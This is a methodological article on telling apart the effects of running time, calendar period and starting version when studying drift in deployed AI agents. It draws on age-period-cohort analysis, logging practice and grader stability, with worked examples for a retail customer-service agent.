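# Separating the effects of running time, calendar period and starting version in long-term studies of deployed AI agents

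## Three explanations for a change in a deployed agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, calling software tools and acting on what they return. Companies now leave such agents in service for months, and an agent's behavior can differ between its first week and its sixth month. Drift is a lasting change of this kind in a measured behavior, whatever its cause. It is fairly easy to measure with good records, but its cause is much harder to find.

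Suppose a retailer uses an agent to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. At launch, it gives a wrong answer in 4 of every 100 conversations. Six months later, the figure is 7.

The agent may have become worse because of how long it has been running. For half a year it has written notes on customers, policies and past cases, and it may now have so many similar notes that it picks the wrong one. If so, the retailer should reset the agent by clearing the notes or restoring an earlier copy of them.

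Alternatively, the agent's environment may have changed. The retailer changed its refund rules in the autumn, the order system began returning dates in a new format, and holiday shoppers ask harder questions. An agent launched yesterday would do just as badly, so resetting the old one would not help. The retailer has to repair the link to the order system or adapt the agent's instructions to the new rules.

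The third explanation is the model the agent started with. That model is the same in the agent's first week and its twenty-sixth, but it can still account for the rise in two ways. Some models may hold up worse than others over the same six months of work, perhaps because they write poorer notes. Or the retailer may be comparing different agents. A dashboard that compares six-month-old agents with agents launched last week also compares an older model with a newer one. In both cases the retailer should choose another model.

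Choosing the wrong remedy can make an agent less accurate. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models, each running inside the coding agent OpenCode, managed their own memory. Every model's accuracy rose above its no-memory level, peaked, and then declined. By step 400, GLM 5.2 was back where it had started and DeepSeek V4 Pro had fallen below its no-memory level. Clearing DeepSeek's memory at that point would have helped, but doing so at the peak would have erased everything the model had gained from it.

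### What can change while the weights stay fixed

An agent can change even if nobody has retrained its model. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same while the model is in use. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own takes in text, produces text and has no memory between calls. Everything that lets the model act over time is outside it.

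Most of that is the harness, the software around the model: its instructions, its tools, its memory system and the rules for what the model sees at each step. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds to the list how the agent recovers from failures and when it may stop. The formula "agent = model + harness" caught on in early 2026 through a series of engineering posts from the software company LangChain, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). For long deployments the formula needs one more term, the stored state, meaning whatever the agent carries from one session to the next, such as notes, memory entries and files. Two agents with the same model and the same harness can behave differently because one has six months of notes and the other has none. (Usage varies. Some writers count the model as part of the harness, and some keep "harness" for the program that calls the model and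 "scaffolding" for its instructions and tool descriptions.)

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, write the process as a single update rule:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

Here $M_t$ is the agent's memory at session $t$, $H_t$ is the dialogue of that session, $U$ is the procedure that writes the dialogue into memory, and $\theta$ is the procedure's settings, including the model that does the writing. Even when $\theta$ is fixed, $M_t$ changes after every session. The agent's model then receives different text for the same question and may give a different answer.

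Some of the decline that Zhu and colleagues describe comes from accumulation alone. Summaries lose details each time the agent rewrites them, and similar entries get confused with one another, so an assistant with many clients quotes the wrong client's budget even though no budget has changed. Other failures also require a change outside the agent. For example, a personal planner keeps enforcing a dietary restriction in its notes after the user has lifted it. This error depends on both an old note and a later change, which suggests that the three explanations cannot always be cleanly separated.

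The harness can change too, often without the knowledge of the people who rely on the agent. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code. Programmers who called the models directly saw no change, and Willison (2026) attributed the problem to the harness rather than the models.

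All three changes happened on specific calendar dates. But the March 26 bug affected only sessions that had already been idle for an hour, so to a user the agent seemed to grow forgetful as its session got older. An effect of calendar period therefore looked like an effect of running time. Anthropic's engineers took over a week to find that bug, even though they could see every change they had shipped.

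### Age, period and cohort

Demographers and epidemiologists have long considered the same three explanations when they study people, and they call them age, period and cohort. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) defines age as the time since birth, period as the calendar date of the observation, and cohort as the time of birth.

Obesity, the running example in Bell's *Age Period Cohort analysis* (2020), shows how each might work. The risk may rise as people get older, which is an age effect. Sedentary work and fattier food may raise the risk for people of all ages at once, which is a period effect. People may also keep for life the eating habits they formed as children, so that a generation raised on better food is slimmer at every age than the one before it. This is a cohort effect, and it can lower a country's obesity rate even if no individual loses weight. Age,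 period and cohort are labels for groups of causes that vary with time, rather than causes in their own right. Bell points out, for example, that the Second World War raised death rates because of the war itself, not because of the particular years in which it took place.

The translation to agents is direct.

| People | Agents | What it stands for | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Running time: days since the agent started | What builds up or wears down through operation | Six months of notes |
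| Period | Calendar period: the date of observation | What changes for all agents at once | New refund rules, a new date format |
| Birth cohort | Start date; agents that share one form a start group | What agents launched at that time had in common | The model on offer at launch |

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, the public health researchers Jiang and Colditz (2026) develop a related mapping in more detail. They base their design on the Nurses' Health Study, which has followed American nurses since 1976. The agent takes the place of the person, and its model, which is fixed at entry, takes the place of the person's genes. Age is measured by the number of tasks completed rather than by days because models differ in speed, so two agents that have run for the same number of days may have done very different amounts of work.

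Their first study followed 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 tasks. The agents opened files they did not need 32% of the time in the first six tasks and 19% of the time in the later twelve, a clear change in behavior with no change of model. It is less clear whether running time caused the drop, because every agent received the tasks in the same order and the later folders may simply have held fewer tempting files. The records cannot separate the effect of experience from that of task content. This problem is harder to solve in long deployments.

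### The Lexis diagram and the identity

The standard picture of the problem is the Lexis diagram, a chart from nineteenth-century demography. Calendar time runs along the bottom and age runs up the side. Each person is represented by a line that starts at the bottom edge on their date of birth and rises to the right at 45 degrees, because each calendar year adds one year of age. Feeney's encyclopedia entry *Lexis Diagram* notes that the vertical axis can also show the time since any other event, such as a marriage, so it can show the time since an agent's launch.

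Suppose three agents started on March 1, June 1 and September 1, 2026. On the diagram they are three parallel diagonals. A vertical line at December 1 crosses them at 275, 183 and 91 days of running time. Comparing the agents along that line holds the date fixed, but the agents that have run longer also started earlier. A horizontal line at 91 days crosses the diagonals at May 31, August 31 and December 1. Running time is now equal, but the agents that started later are also observed later. Following a single agent along its diagonal holds the start date fixed, but running time and calendar date advance together. *Dissecting the Lexis Table* (Fosse, 2023) covers the same three comparisons for tables of survey data, each of which holds one of the three quantities fixed while the other two change together.

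The retailer watched a single agent from June to December, so the agent's running time and the calendar date advanced together. The retailer cannot tell from its records whether the agent got worse because it had been running for six months or because summer had given way to the holiday season.

Behind the geometry is one line of arithmetic:

**running time = observation date − start date**

This is the age-period-cohort identity applied to agents, and it holds exactly for every observation of every agent. Any two of the quantities determine the third, so, as *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (2020) puts it, there are in a strong statistical sense only two pieces of information. Adding more agents to the records only adds parallel diagonals at the same angle. As a little algebra shows, different combinations of steady trends in the three quantities can therefore produce exactly the same records.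 For people, Bell can think of only two ways around this: a time machine, or a technology that ages someone without time passing.

The age-period-cohort identity has already been a problem in data on agents. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) tracked several measures of how novel agents' posts were on the social network Moltbook. On one measure, every start group declined over its first weeks, whatever the dates of those weeks, and all the groups rose together after a break in data coverage in April. On a Lexis diagram, the decline appears low on each diagonal, which points to running time. The rise appears on one vertical line, which points to the calendar, though it may reflect only a change in what the researchers could collect. The paper names the identity as the obstacle to going further and adds that no choice of standard errors removes it.

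The human version of the problem is about 150 years old. *Age-period-cohort analysis in the 1870s* (Keiding, 2011) dates the first burst of work to 1868–1880, nearly all of it in German. *The Lexis diagram, a misnomer* (Vandeschrick, 2001) credits the version of the diagram now in use to Brasche in 1870, five years before Wilhelm Lexis published his own. In the classic application, *The Age Selection of Mortality From Tuberculosis in Successive Decades* (1939), the epidemiologist Wade Hampton Frost observed that adult deaths from tuberculosis in Massachusetts in 1930 peaked at ages 50 to 59, which made it look as if the disease had become one of later life. When he followed people born in the same decade, each group had peaked at 20 to 29. The older people of 1930 belonged to generations whose death rates had been higher all along. Frost credited the Norwegian K. F. Andvord with noticing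 the pattern first, but according to Comstock's *Cohort analysis* (2001), it was Frost's paper, published after his death, that drew attention to the method. In 1965 the demographer Norman Ryder brought the idea into sociology, arguing that a society can change as one cohort replaces another, even if no individual changes. In 1973 Mason and colleagues published a statistical model with separate effects for age, period and cohort, and researchers have argued ever since over how to estimate it. Ryder thought they should stop, and in 1979 he called the separation of the three "a question without an answer," a remark quoted in Fosse and Winship's *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (2023).

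### Start date and starting version

Ryder was writing about people, whose birth dates determine much about their early lives. Someone born in 1950 had a childhood in the 1950s, which nobody born today can have. An agent's start date is less closely tied to its starting version, the model and harness it began with, so it helps to treat the two separately.

Launch date and starting version will look almost the same in most company records, since operators usually, but not always, launch agents on whatever version is current. Anthropic's April 16 instruction affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which were all in service in Claude Code at the same time, so two agents launched that week could have begun on different versions. Jiang and Colditz's comparison with genes fits the starting version better than a comparison with birth year does, because people born on the same day have different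 genes. The gene comparison is still imperfect, since an operator can replace an agent's model during deployment.

An operator can also start an old version today, provided that the model is still available and someone has kept the harness. The agent then has a running time of zero, today's date and, for example, last spring's version. The identity still fixes its start date as today but doesn't limit which version it can be. Demographers can't give a baby born today a 1950 childhood, so researchers can run experiments with agents that would be impossible with people.

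## What to decide and record before the study begins

Most of what a study of drift needs has to be saved at the time. An operator can restart last spring's version only if somebody kept it, and nobody can go back in December to record the prompt an agent was using in June. The decisions below should therefore be made before launch, or as soon after it as possible.

### State the comparison as an intervention

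"Does the agent get worse as it gets older?" is too vague to test. A testable question names something a person could do to the agent and says what stays the same while they do it. For the retailer, it might be: how many more wrong answers does the agent give on December 1 than the same agent would give on the same date, with the same model and harness, if its stored state were empty? Writing $Y$ for the error rate, $S_t$ for the stored state at date $t$ and $v$ for the version, the quantity is

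$$\Delta(t) = Y(S_t, t, v) - Y(\varnothing, t, v)$$

The date and version are the same in both terms, so $\Delta$ measures the effect of everything the agent has accumulated while running. If $\Delta$ is positive, a reset would help; if it is negative, the notes are helping.

Running the agent from December, with its notes, in June's environment would show the effect of calendar period. Giving the agent a different model on its first day would show the effect of starting version.

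Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Remembering More, Risking More* why such a comparison is needed. They ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, dated January 2000 to August 2001, when the company was nearing collapse. The cumulative count of safety violations, such as leaks of private information, rose as the assistant's memory grew, but it also rose for an assistant with no memory. Cumulative counts cannot fall, and the mail was becoming heavier and more sensitive, so only the difference between the two assistants is evidence about memory.

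In their main experiments, they count a violation as caused by memory if the response with memory is unsafe, the matched response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to a stored item. By this count, violations still became more common as memory accumulated. But the definition leaves out cases where memory prevents a violation, so it measures only the harm that memory adds, while a retailer deciding whether to reset an agent needs to know the net effect.

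The word "empty" also needs a definition, because clearing only the agent's notes is a different intervention from clearing its notes, working files and customer preferences. If the reset also deletes the agent's login for the order system, the fresh agent will fail for reasons unrelated to age.

### Choose the unit of running time

Days are the default unit, but they aren't always the best one.

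| Unit | What it captures | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Notes going out of date, credentials expiring | An idle agent ages as fast as a busy one |
| Sessions | How often the agent has saved its state and started again from it | One session may be a single question, another a full day's work |
| Tasks | Experience of the work | A quick lookup counts as much as a long project |
| Tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | Volume of text handled | Repetition counts as much as new material, and models divide text differently |
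| Memory rewrites | How often the agent has summarized or reorganized its notes | Says little about a memory that only adds entries |

The right unit of running time depends on what the investigator thinks is making the agent worse. Zhu and colleagues compared memory systems over the same 50 sessions. With GPT-4o mini as the model, a memory that kept rewriting a summary had lost 88% of the tested facts by the end, while one that stored the original passages had lost none. Rewrites are the natural unit for that kind of loss. But the second memory's accuracy on facts it still held fell by 37 percentage points as similar entries accumulated. For that problem, the number of stored entries or the volume of text is a better unit.

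Their sessions all ran to roughly 1,700 to 2,000 words, so counting sessions and counting tokens would have given much the same answer. Session lengths are rarely this similar in live deployments. Logging all five units takes little effort, but the study plan should name one as the main unit before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise an analyst can try each one and report the one with the steepest trend.

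Counting tasks may seem to offer an escape from the age-period-cohort identity, since an agent's task count isn't a date. Whether it does depends on how fast the agents work. If agent $i$ starts on date $s_i$ and completes $r_i$ tasks a day, its task count at date $t$ is

$$K_i = r_i\,(t - s_i)$$

If every agent handles 200 tasks a day, $K_i$ is 200 times the number of days, so the identity still holds in different units. It also holds if the pace changes over the year but changes equally for all agents. Two agents with the same start date will then have the same task count on any given day. The link between task count and these dates weakens only when some agents work faster than others.

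Suppose the retailer launches two agents on June 1. One serves the web shop and handles 200 tasks a day, and the other serves trade customers and handles 20. By December 1, after 183 days, they have completed 36,600 and 3,660 tasks. The retailer now has what it wanted, two agents with the same dates and very different amounts of experience. But trade customers also ask different questions, so if the web-shop agent makes more mistakes, the cause could be its experience or its customers.

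An agent's work rate is a possible confounder, meaning something related to both the supposed cause and the outcome. It can also mislead in other ways. A manager may send more work to agents that are doing well, which makes experience look beneficial. A faster model may finish more tasks, so the rate partly reflects the starting version. The best remedy is to assign workloads at random among agents that share a version and draw on the same customers. If that isn't possible, the log should record each agent's rate and the reason for it.

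### What to log

**The model.** A product name isn't enough to identify the model, because a provider can point the same name at a new one. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) repeated a May experiment in August under an undated model name, so the difference between the two runs may include a change of model. For the main experiment in October, Yorke used a dated identifier, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. For models with downloadable weights, the equivalent is a revision hash, which identifies the exact files. Zhang and Yang (2026) recorded one for each model they compared in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*.

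Even a carefully recorded model identifier needs checking, because the provider can change the model without notice. To catch such changes, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, sent the same 12 essays to every model at the start, middle and end of data collection. Partway through, the provider withdrew one of the models, and all 12 requests to it failed.

The log should hold the full text of the prompt and tool descriptions, or a hash that identifies a saved copy. It should also record the memory settings, including any size limit and the model that writes the notes. That model needs its own entry, because an operator can replace it without changing the model that answers customers.

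The change log should include **every change event**, both in the agent (model replacements, prompt revisions, memory clean-ups and migrations) and outside it (such as a new database format or refund policy). Each entry needs a time, a description, the agents affected and any condition on when the change applies. For example, an entry for Anthropic's March 26 bug that gave only the date would not have shown why the bug looked like aging. A complete log also lets an analyst work with the changes themselves instead of using calendar dates as a proxy.

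**The user mix.** Weekly shares by customer type, language and kind of request are usually enough to show that December's customers differ from June's.

**Raw outputs.** A log should keep each complete output, whether the software could read it, and what the software did if it could not, because scores alone can't be checked later. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models debate which of two answers was better, and for some pairs accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points. But their software saved the verdicts without the full responses and recorded "A" when it couldn't read a first-round verdict, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from debate and how much from that default.

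The study needs to record each agent's retirement and the reason for it. Jiang and Colditz planned to stop counting an agent at its last completed task if a technical fault removed it, though no agent in their studies left early. Companies can expect to lose some agents. "Replaced after complaints" and "contract ended" need separate codes, because when an operator retires its worst agents, the old ones that remain look unusually good.

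### Test a copy, then discard it

People who take the same cognitive test every few years get better at it, which can hide a real decline. Elman, Buchholz and colleagues followed 1,608 American men through up to four rounds of testing over 20 years (*Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing*, 2025). In the second and third rounds, they also recruited men of the same age who had never taken the tests, and estimated the practice effect by comparing them with the returning men. They detected it on 12 of 30 measures at the first follow-up and on 7 at the third. Correcting for it raised the estimated rate of mild cognitive impairment in the last round from 16.3% to 21%.

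An agent's memory can store details of the test itself. *RSIAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a damaged slide presentation. The agent's notes identified the file as one it had seen before and listed where the damage was. It scored 0.80 in 19 steps with those notes, compared with 0.40 in 35 steps without any memory. These are single runs, and the memory was working as designed. In a study of drift, though, the same gain would look like the agent getting better at its ordinary work the longer it ran.

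Agents don't always improve with practice. Bojie Li's *PreAct* (2026) describes a system that turns a successful run into a small program and replays it when the task comes up again. Repeat runs were 8.5 to 13 times faster, but when the system stored programs without first checking that they worked, faulty ones accumulated and the repeat runs got worse. In *REM* (2026), a coding agent solved 22 to 24 of 99 tasks when given summaries or records of past runs, and 23 without them. *Evo-Memory* (2025) found larger gains from memory where tasks resembled one another, so an agent given an identical test every month may improve more than it would on varied tasks.

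The size and even the direction of the effect are hard to predict, so it is better to prevent it than to correct for it. Elman and colleagues couldn't prevent it, because a person can't be returned to their state before a test. An agent's operator can save a snapshot of the stored state, load it into a copy, give the copy one test item, keep the output and delete the copy. Each item starts from the same snapshot, so nothing carries over between items. Running the same items on a copy with empty stored state gives the second term of $\Delta(t)$.

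Al-Tawaha and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both tested agents without letting the test change their memory. The simplest way to do this is to make the memory read-only, but an agent that normally takes notes during a task may behave differently when it can't. To avoid this, a study can test a copy of the agent, let the copy write to its memory as usual, and delete it afterwards. The copy also has to be cut off from live systems, or it may issue real refunds or leave entries in a shared database that the working agent later reads.

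The test items should resemble the agent's real work. When Zhu and colleagues turned direct questions about stored facts into requests that depended on those facts, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the memory systems they tested. A test made of direct questions would overstate the agent's reliability.

Each item also needs several runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero wherever they could control it. Agents still often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. The researchers call for repeating such tests over time, since reliability can decline unnoticed as an agent's surroundings change. But repeated runs don't replace a large set of items. The retailer wants to detect a rise from 4 to 7 errors per 100. With 100 independent conversations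 at each date, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, which is larger than the 3-point rise. With 1,000 at each date, it is about 1 point.

Practice effects may be worth studying separately. In *Beyond retest gains*, people whose memory scores improved more than expected after a first test also tended to have better cognitive trajectories. An operator who wants to know how well an agent learns from repetition can test a spare agent repeatedly without resetting it.

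### Keep the grader and the test set stable

Many tasks have no answer key, so operators often use a second language model as a grader (researchers usually call it a judge) to score the outputs. If the grader changes in October, the scores of all agents may shift that month, whatever their age or version, which would look exactly like a period effect.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warned that providers can update or retire graders without notice, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. In 2026, Sunkavalli measured this problem by having 12 models grade student essays and comparing five pairs of older and newer versions. Grading severity changed between versions in all five pairs, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school's dashboard would have shown the largest change as a false 133-point decline between groups of students. Calibrating the graders against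 human-scored essays reduced that decline to 0.1 points.

A newer grader can be more lenient than the version it replaces. Zhang and Yang had successive versions of three models grade fixed sets of research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, while Gemma 4 may have been slightly stricter than Gemma 3. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments differed from one proposal to the next.

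Rescoring archived outputs can separate a change in the grader from a change in the agent's answers. Let $G_0$ be the old grader, $G_1$ the new one, and $O$ the outputs from a given month. The change on the dashboard splits into two parts:

$$G_1(O_{\text{Dec}}) - G_0(O_{\text{Jun}}) = \underbrace{G_0(O_{\text{Dec}}) - G_0(O_{\text{Jun}})}_{\text{change in outputs}} + \underbrace{G_1(O_{\text{Dec}}) - G_0(O_{\text{Dec}})}_{\text{change in grader}}$$

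Suppose the old grader found 4 errors per 100 outputs in June and the new one finds 7 in December. If the retailer runs the old grader on December's outputs and gets 5, then two of the three extra errors come from the change of grader and one comes from the change in the agent's answers.

The retailer should also run the new grader on June's outputs. If the two graders differ by 2 points there as well, a simple correction may be enough. Otherwise, the gap depends on what they are grading. The newer version of Gemma, for example, was stricter on some levels of proposal quality and more lenient on others. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating when only the overall level of the scores has moved, rescoring everything when the ranking has changed, and rejecting the new grader when it no longer distinguishes good work from bad. They estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed set of items are enough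 to tell which case applies.

Freezing the grader doesn't remove all the noise. Yorke reran an unchanged, dated version of GPT-4.1 on 500 pairs of answers. The overall score moved by about 1 point out of 100, but the verdict (a win for either answer or a tie) changed for 21.2% of the pairs. The retailer therefore can't be sure of its one remaining extra error until it has run the old grader twice on the same outputs. Lists of which conversations went wrong are even less reliable than the average score.

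A hosted grader may also disappear, as one did in Sunkavalli's study. One precaution is to use a model whose weights the operator can keep. Another is to keep a fixed set of anchors, which are old outputs that people have already scored. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixed anchors into the grader's regular work. A worse agent can't alter the anchors, so if their scores move away from the human ones, the grader has changed. The method detected an unannounced version change in 60 of 60 runs and never attributed it to the agent. Repeating a significance test after every new observation, which is common practice, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Twenty anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts in Sunkavalli's study, but the smallest shift required about 100.

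*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can stop agreeing with people when the cases or policies change. The retailer's June grader applies the June refund rules, so it would mark correct December answers as errors. It needs the policy in force on the date of each conversation, and people should check a sample of recent scores by hand. Where a fixed rule can do the scoring, it is usually better. Jiang and Colditz used rules written in advance to score agents' behavior from their logs. A human reviewer checked 50 tasks in each of the two studies and agreed with the rules every time.

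Changes to the test set cause the same problem as changes to the grader. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks. When they dropped those tasks, accuracy rose for every agent, though no agent had changed. An operator who corrects a test during a study should recalculate the earlier scores on the corrected items and report any new items separately.

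### A sample log row and a checklist

This is how one row might look for the retailer's web-shop agent. The names and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and status | web-03, active (retirement date and reason: none) |
| Start date; observation date | 2026-06-01; 2026-12-01 |
| Running time | 183 days; 30,500 sessions; 36,600 tasks; 98 million tokens; 366 memory rewrites |
| Work rate and reason | 200 tasks a day; random share of web-shop traffic |
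| Starting version | model-a-2026-05-14, harness 2.3 |
| Current version | model-a-2026-05-14, harness 2.5 |
| Prompt and tools | prompt hash 7c1e; order tool 4.1; refund tool 2.0 |
| Memory settings | notes written by model-b-2026-04-02; limit 8,000 words; rewrite every 100 tasks |
| Changes since last row | 2026-11-12, 09:00: new date format in order tool; all agents, all sessions |
| User mix | 71% returning customers; 38% refund requests; 12% not in English |
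| Test | set 1.0; 1,000 items, 5 runs each; copy of snapshot 1201, deleted after use |
| Grader | model-c-2026-03-20; rubric 1.0; refund policy of 2026-10-05 |
| Results | 5.0 errors per 100; 3.8 with empty stored state |
| Raw outputs | archive 1201; 3 unreadable, marked as missing |

Before launch:

- Write down the comparison, the meaning of "empty", the outcome and the main unit of running time.
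- Save everything needed to start the same version again, and try starting it once.
- Fix the test set, have people score the anchors, and run the grader twice on the same outputs.

While the agent is running:

- Test discarded copies on a fixed schedule, with and without stored state.
- Record each change on the day it happens, including changes made by suppliers.
- Before switching graders, run the old and new ones on the same archived outputs.

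When an agent retires:

- Take a final snapshot before shutting it down.
- Record who decided to retire it and why, while they still remember.

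## Why logs alone cannot separate the three trends

A retailer that follows this checklist will have an accurate error rate for every agent on every test date. But if the trends are steady, the log contains only two independent numbers, which is too few to determine the three separate effects of running time, the calendar and the starting version.

### Two equations for three slopes

Most age-period-cohort studies start from an additive model, which treats the outcome as a sum of separate contributions from age, period and cohort. For agents, if each contribution is a straight line, the model is

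$$Y = \mu + \alpha a + \pi p + \gamma s + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the error rate, $a$ is running time, $p$ is the calendar date and $s$ is the start date, all three in months. The slopes α, π and γ are the errors per 100 conversations that one more month of each would add if the other two stayed the same. The remaining terms are a baseline, $\mu$, and random noise, $\varepsilon$. (The model also assumes that a month of calendar time affects every agent equally, which isn't always true.)

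The other two can't both stay the same, however. Running time is the date minus the start date, so $p$ always equals $a + s$. When Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, substitute this identity into the model, one of the three terms disappears:

$$Y = \mu + (\alpha + \pi)\,a + (\pi + \gamma)\,s + \varepsilon$$

A regression can estimate the two sums in brackets, but not the slopes inside them. Each sum matches a comparison that an operator might make:

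- Within one agent, errors change by α + π a month.
- Between agents at the same running time, errors change by π + γ for each month of later start.

An operator can also compare older and newer agents on the same date. An agent that started a month earlier differs from the newer one by α − γ. This comparison adds no information, because α − γ equals (α + π) − (π + γ).

Many sets of slopes therefore fit the same log. Take any set that fits, choose any number $v$, add it to α and γ, and subtract it from π. Every prediction changes by

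$$va - vp + vs = v(a - p + s) = 0$$

Statisticians call this a failure of identification: even unlimited data of this kind would not determine the three slopes.

### Three explanations of one table

Suppose the retailer launches one agent a month, and errors climb faster than in the earlier example. The log shows these errors per 100 conversations:

| Agent started in | June | July | August | September |
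|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| July | | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| August | | | 6 | 9 |
| September | | | | 7 |

Every agent gets worse by 3 points a month, and each new agent starts out 1 point worse than the one launched the month before. So α + π = 3 and π + γ = 1. Here are three of the many explanations that fit, with the error rate each implies if the retailer resets the June agent in September but keeps its June version. (The last column assumes that the agent's stored state carries the whole effect of running time.)

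| Explanation | α | π | γ | June agent in September after a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale notes | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mixed causes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Harder environment | 0 | 3 | −2 | 13 |

For example, in September the July agent has run for two months, the date is three months after June, and the agent started one month after June. The stale-notes explanation gives 4 + 3×2 + 0×3 + 1×1 = 11. Mixed causes give 4 + 2×2 + 1×3 + 0×1 = 11, and a harder environment gives 4 + 0×2 + 3×3 − 2×1 = 11. The three explanations also agree on the other nine entries.

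The right remedy depends on the cause. If stale notes cause the extra errors, a reset cuts the June agent's errors from 13 to 4, and the retailer should keep launching agents with June's version because later versions are slightly worse. If the environment has become harder, a reset does not help. The retailer should instead adapt the agents to the new conditions and move to the latest version, since each month's version is 2 points better than the last. If the causes are mixed, a reset removes six of the nine extra errors and the choice of version makes no difference.

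An agent started in September on June's version could separate the three trends, but the log contains none because the retailer launches agents only on the current version.

Some practical questions can be answered without knowing the three slopes. If the retailer retires the June agent and launches a new one on September's version, it can expect 7 errors per 100 instead of 13, whichever explanation is true, because the log already contains such an agent. If the trends continue, the forecast for the June agent in October is also the same under all three explanations, at 16 errors per 100. Fannon and Nielsen (2018), in *Age-period cohort models*, include forecasting among the questions these models can answer, such as predicting how many school places a country will need. They also point out that the problem is harmless when time is only something to adjust for. For instance, a retailer comparing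 two memory limits can fix the slopes in any convenient way, since every choice makes the same adjustment.

A log with no trend is no easier to interpret. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, gives an example from American politics in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2008). Suppose that support for the Democrats rises by 1% a year overall, that each person becomes 1% more likely to be a Republican with every year of age, and that each birth cohort is 1% more Republican than the one before. The three trends cancel exactly, and surveys show no change. An agent error log would also show no change if notes added one error a month, the environment got easier by one error a month, and each version started one error worse than the last. Gelman doubts that the political example makes much sense, because it is hard to say what a trend toward the Democrats means if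 each new cohort exactly cancels it. That objection is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of politics that the survey data don't contain.

### What more data can add

The retailer's estimates of the monthly rise of 3 points and the launch difference of 1 point are only rough with four agents and would be very precise with 4,000, but all three explanations would still fit. Fosse and Winship distinguish this problem from a sampling problem, which a larger sample reduces. Following the agents for another year adds entries to each row of the table, but they continue to rise by 3 points a month. Testing every day instead of every month doesn't help either, because the identity also holds when time is measured in days.

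A retailer with only the June agent can estimate α + π. Adding the July agent lets it estimate π + γ as well, but further start groups provide no more equations for the slopes. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* makes the same point about psychology. Following several cohorts over time doesn't separate the three trends, even if researchers observe the whole population, though they sometimes expect it to.

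Real effects are rarely perfectly straight, and their departures from a straight line, called curvature, can be identified from the log. Adding $v$ to a slope tilts the whole line but leaves its bends unchanged. Suppose a new date format in the order system adds 2 errors per 100 for all agents from August on. The June agent's record becomes 4, 7, 12, 15, and the July agent's becomes 5, 10, 13. Both agents worsen by 5 points between July and August and by 3 points in every other month. The jump came on the same date for both, although one had been running a month longer, so it is a calendar effect. If each agent had instead jumped on reaching its second month, the cause would be running time. If only the August agent's whole row were 4 points higher than expected from the neighboring rows, the retailer should look at the version it launched that month. Identifying these breaks requires several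 start groups, because a single agent reaches its second month and August at the same time.

Economists use such breaks to study crises. Fannon and Nielsen give the example of comparing the change in consumption from 2008 to 2009 with the change from 2007 to 2008, which measures the effect of the financial crisis without estimating the underlying trend. They also cite McKenzie's study, which used the sudden fall in consumption during the Mexican peso crisis. The comparison assumes that the shock affects all cohorts in the same way. Anthropic's March 26 bug would have violated that assumption because it affected only long-idle sessions.

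However, the slope can't be determined from the curvature. Suppose every agent's errors rise by 3 points a month for four months and by 1 point a month after that. If the agents reached their fourth month on different dates, we can tell from the log that the monthly effect of running time drops by 2 points at that age. Under the stale-notes explanation, the effect goes from 3 to 1, so the notes continue to do harm, but more slowly. Under the harder-environment explanation, it goes from 0 to −2, so the agents begin to benefit from experience after four months. A retailer that sees errors rise more slowly therefore still can't tell whether older agents need a reset.

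### How ordinary regressions choose an answer

An analyst who fits all three trends often gets a full set of estimates anyway. The method has then fixed a value of $v$, and the analyst can usually work out how.

The simplest choice is to leave out one of the three variables. If the retailer regresses errors on running time and start date alone, it assumes π = 0 and gets the stale-notes explanation. Leaving out the start date gives the mixed-causes explanation, and leaving out running time gives the harder-environment explanation. All three regressions fit the table perfectly, so the retailer can't use fit to choose between them. Fosse and Winship think many researchers who drop a variable don't realize they are making this choice. Dropping a variable also assumes that its effect has no curvature, even though the log could have identified that curvature.

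In a less obvious method, dating from the 1970s, the analyst gives every month of running time, every calendar date and every start group its own coefficient, then sets two of the coefficients equal. On the retailer's table, assuming that June and July had the same calendar effect is equivalent to assuming there was no calendar trend at all, though it looks far more modest. The calendar effect there is a straight line, and a straight line that is level between two months is level everywhere, so this method too produces the stale-notes explanation. Fannon and Nielsen compare a restriction on the first two periods with one on the first two ages, neither of which is testable, and show that the same data yield very different-looking effects.

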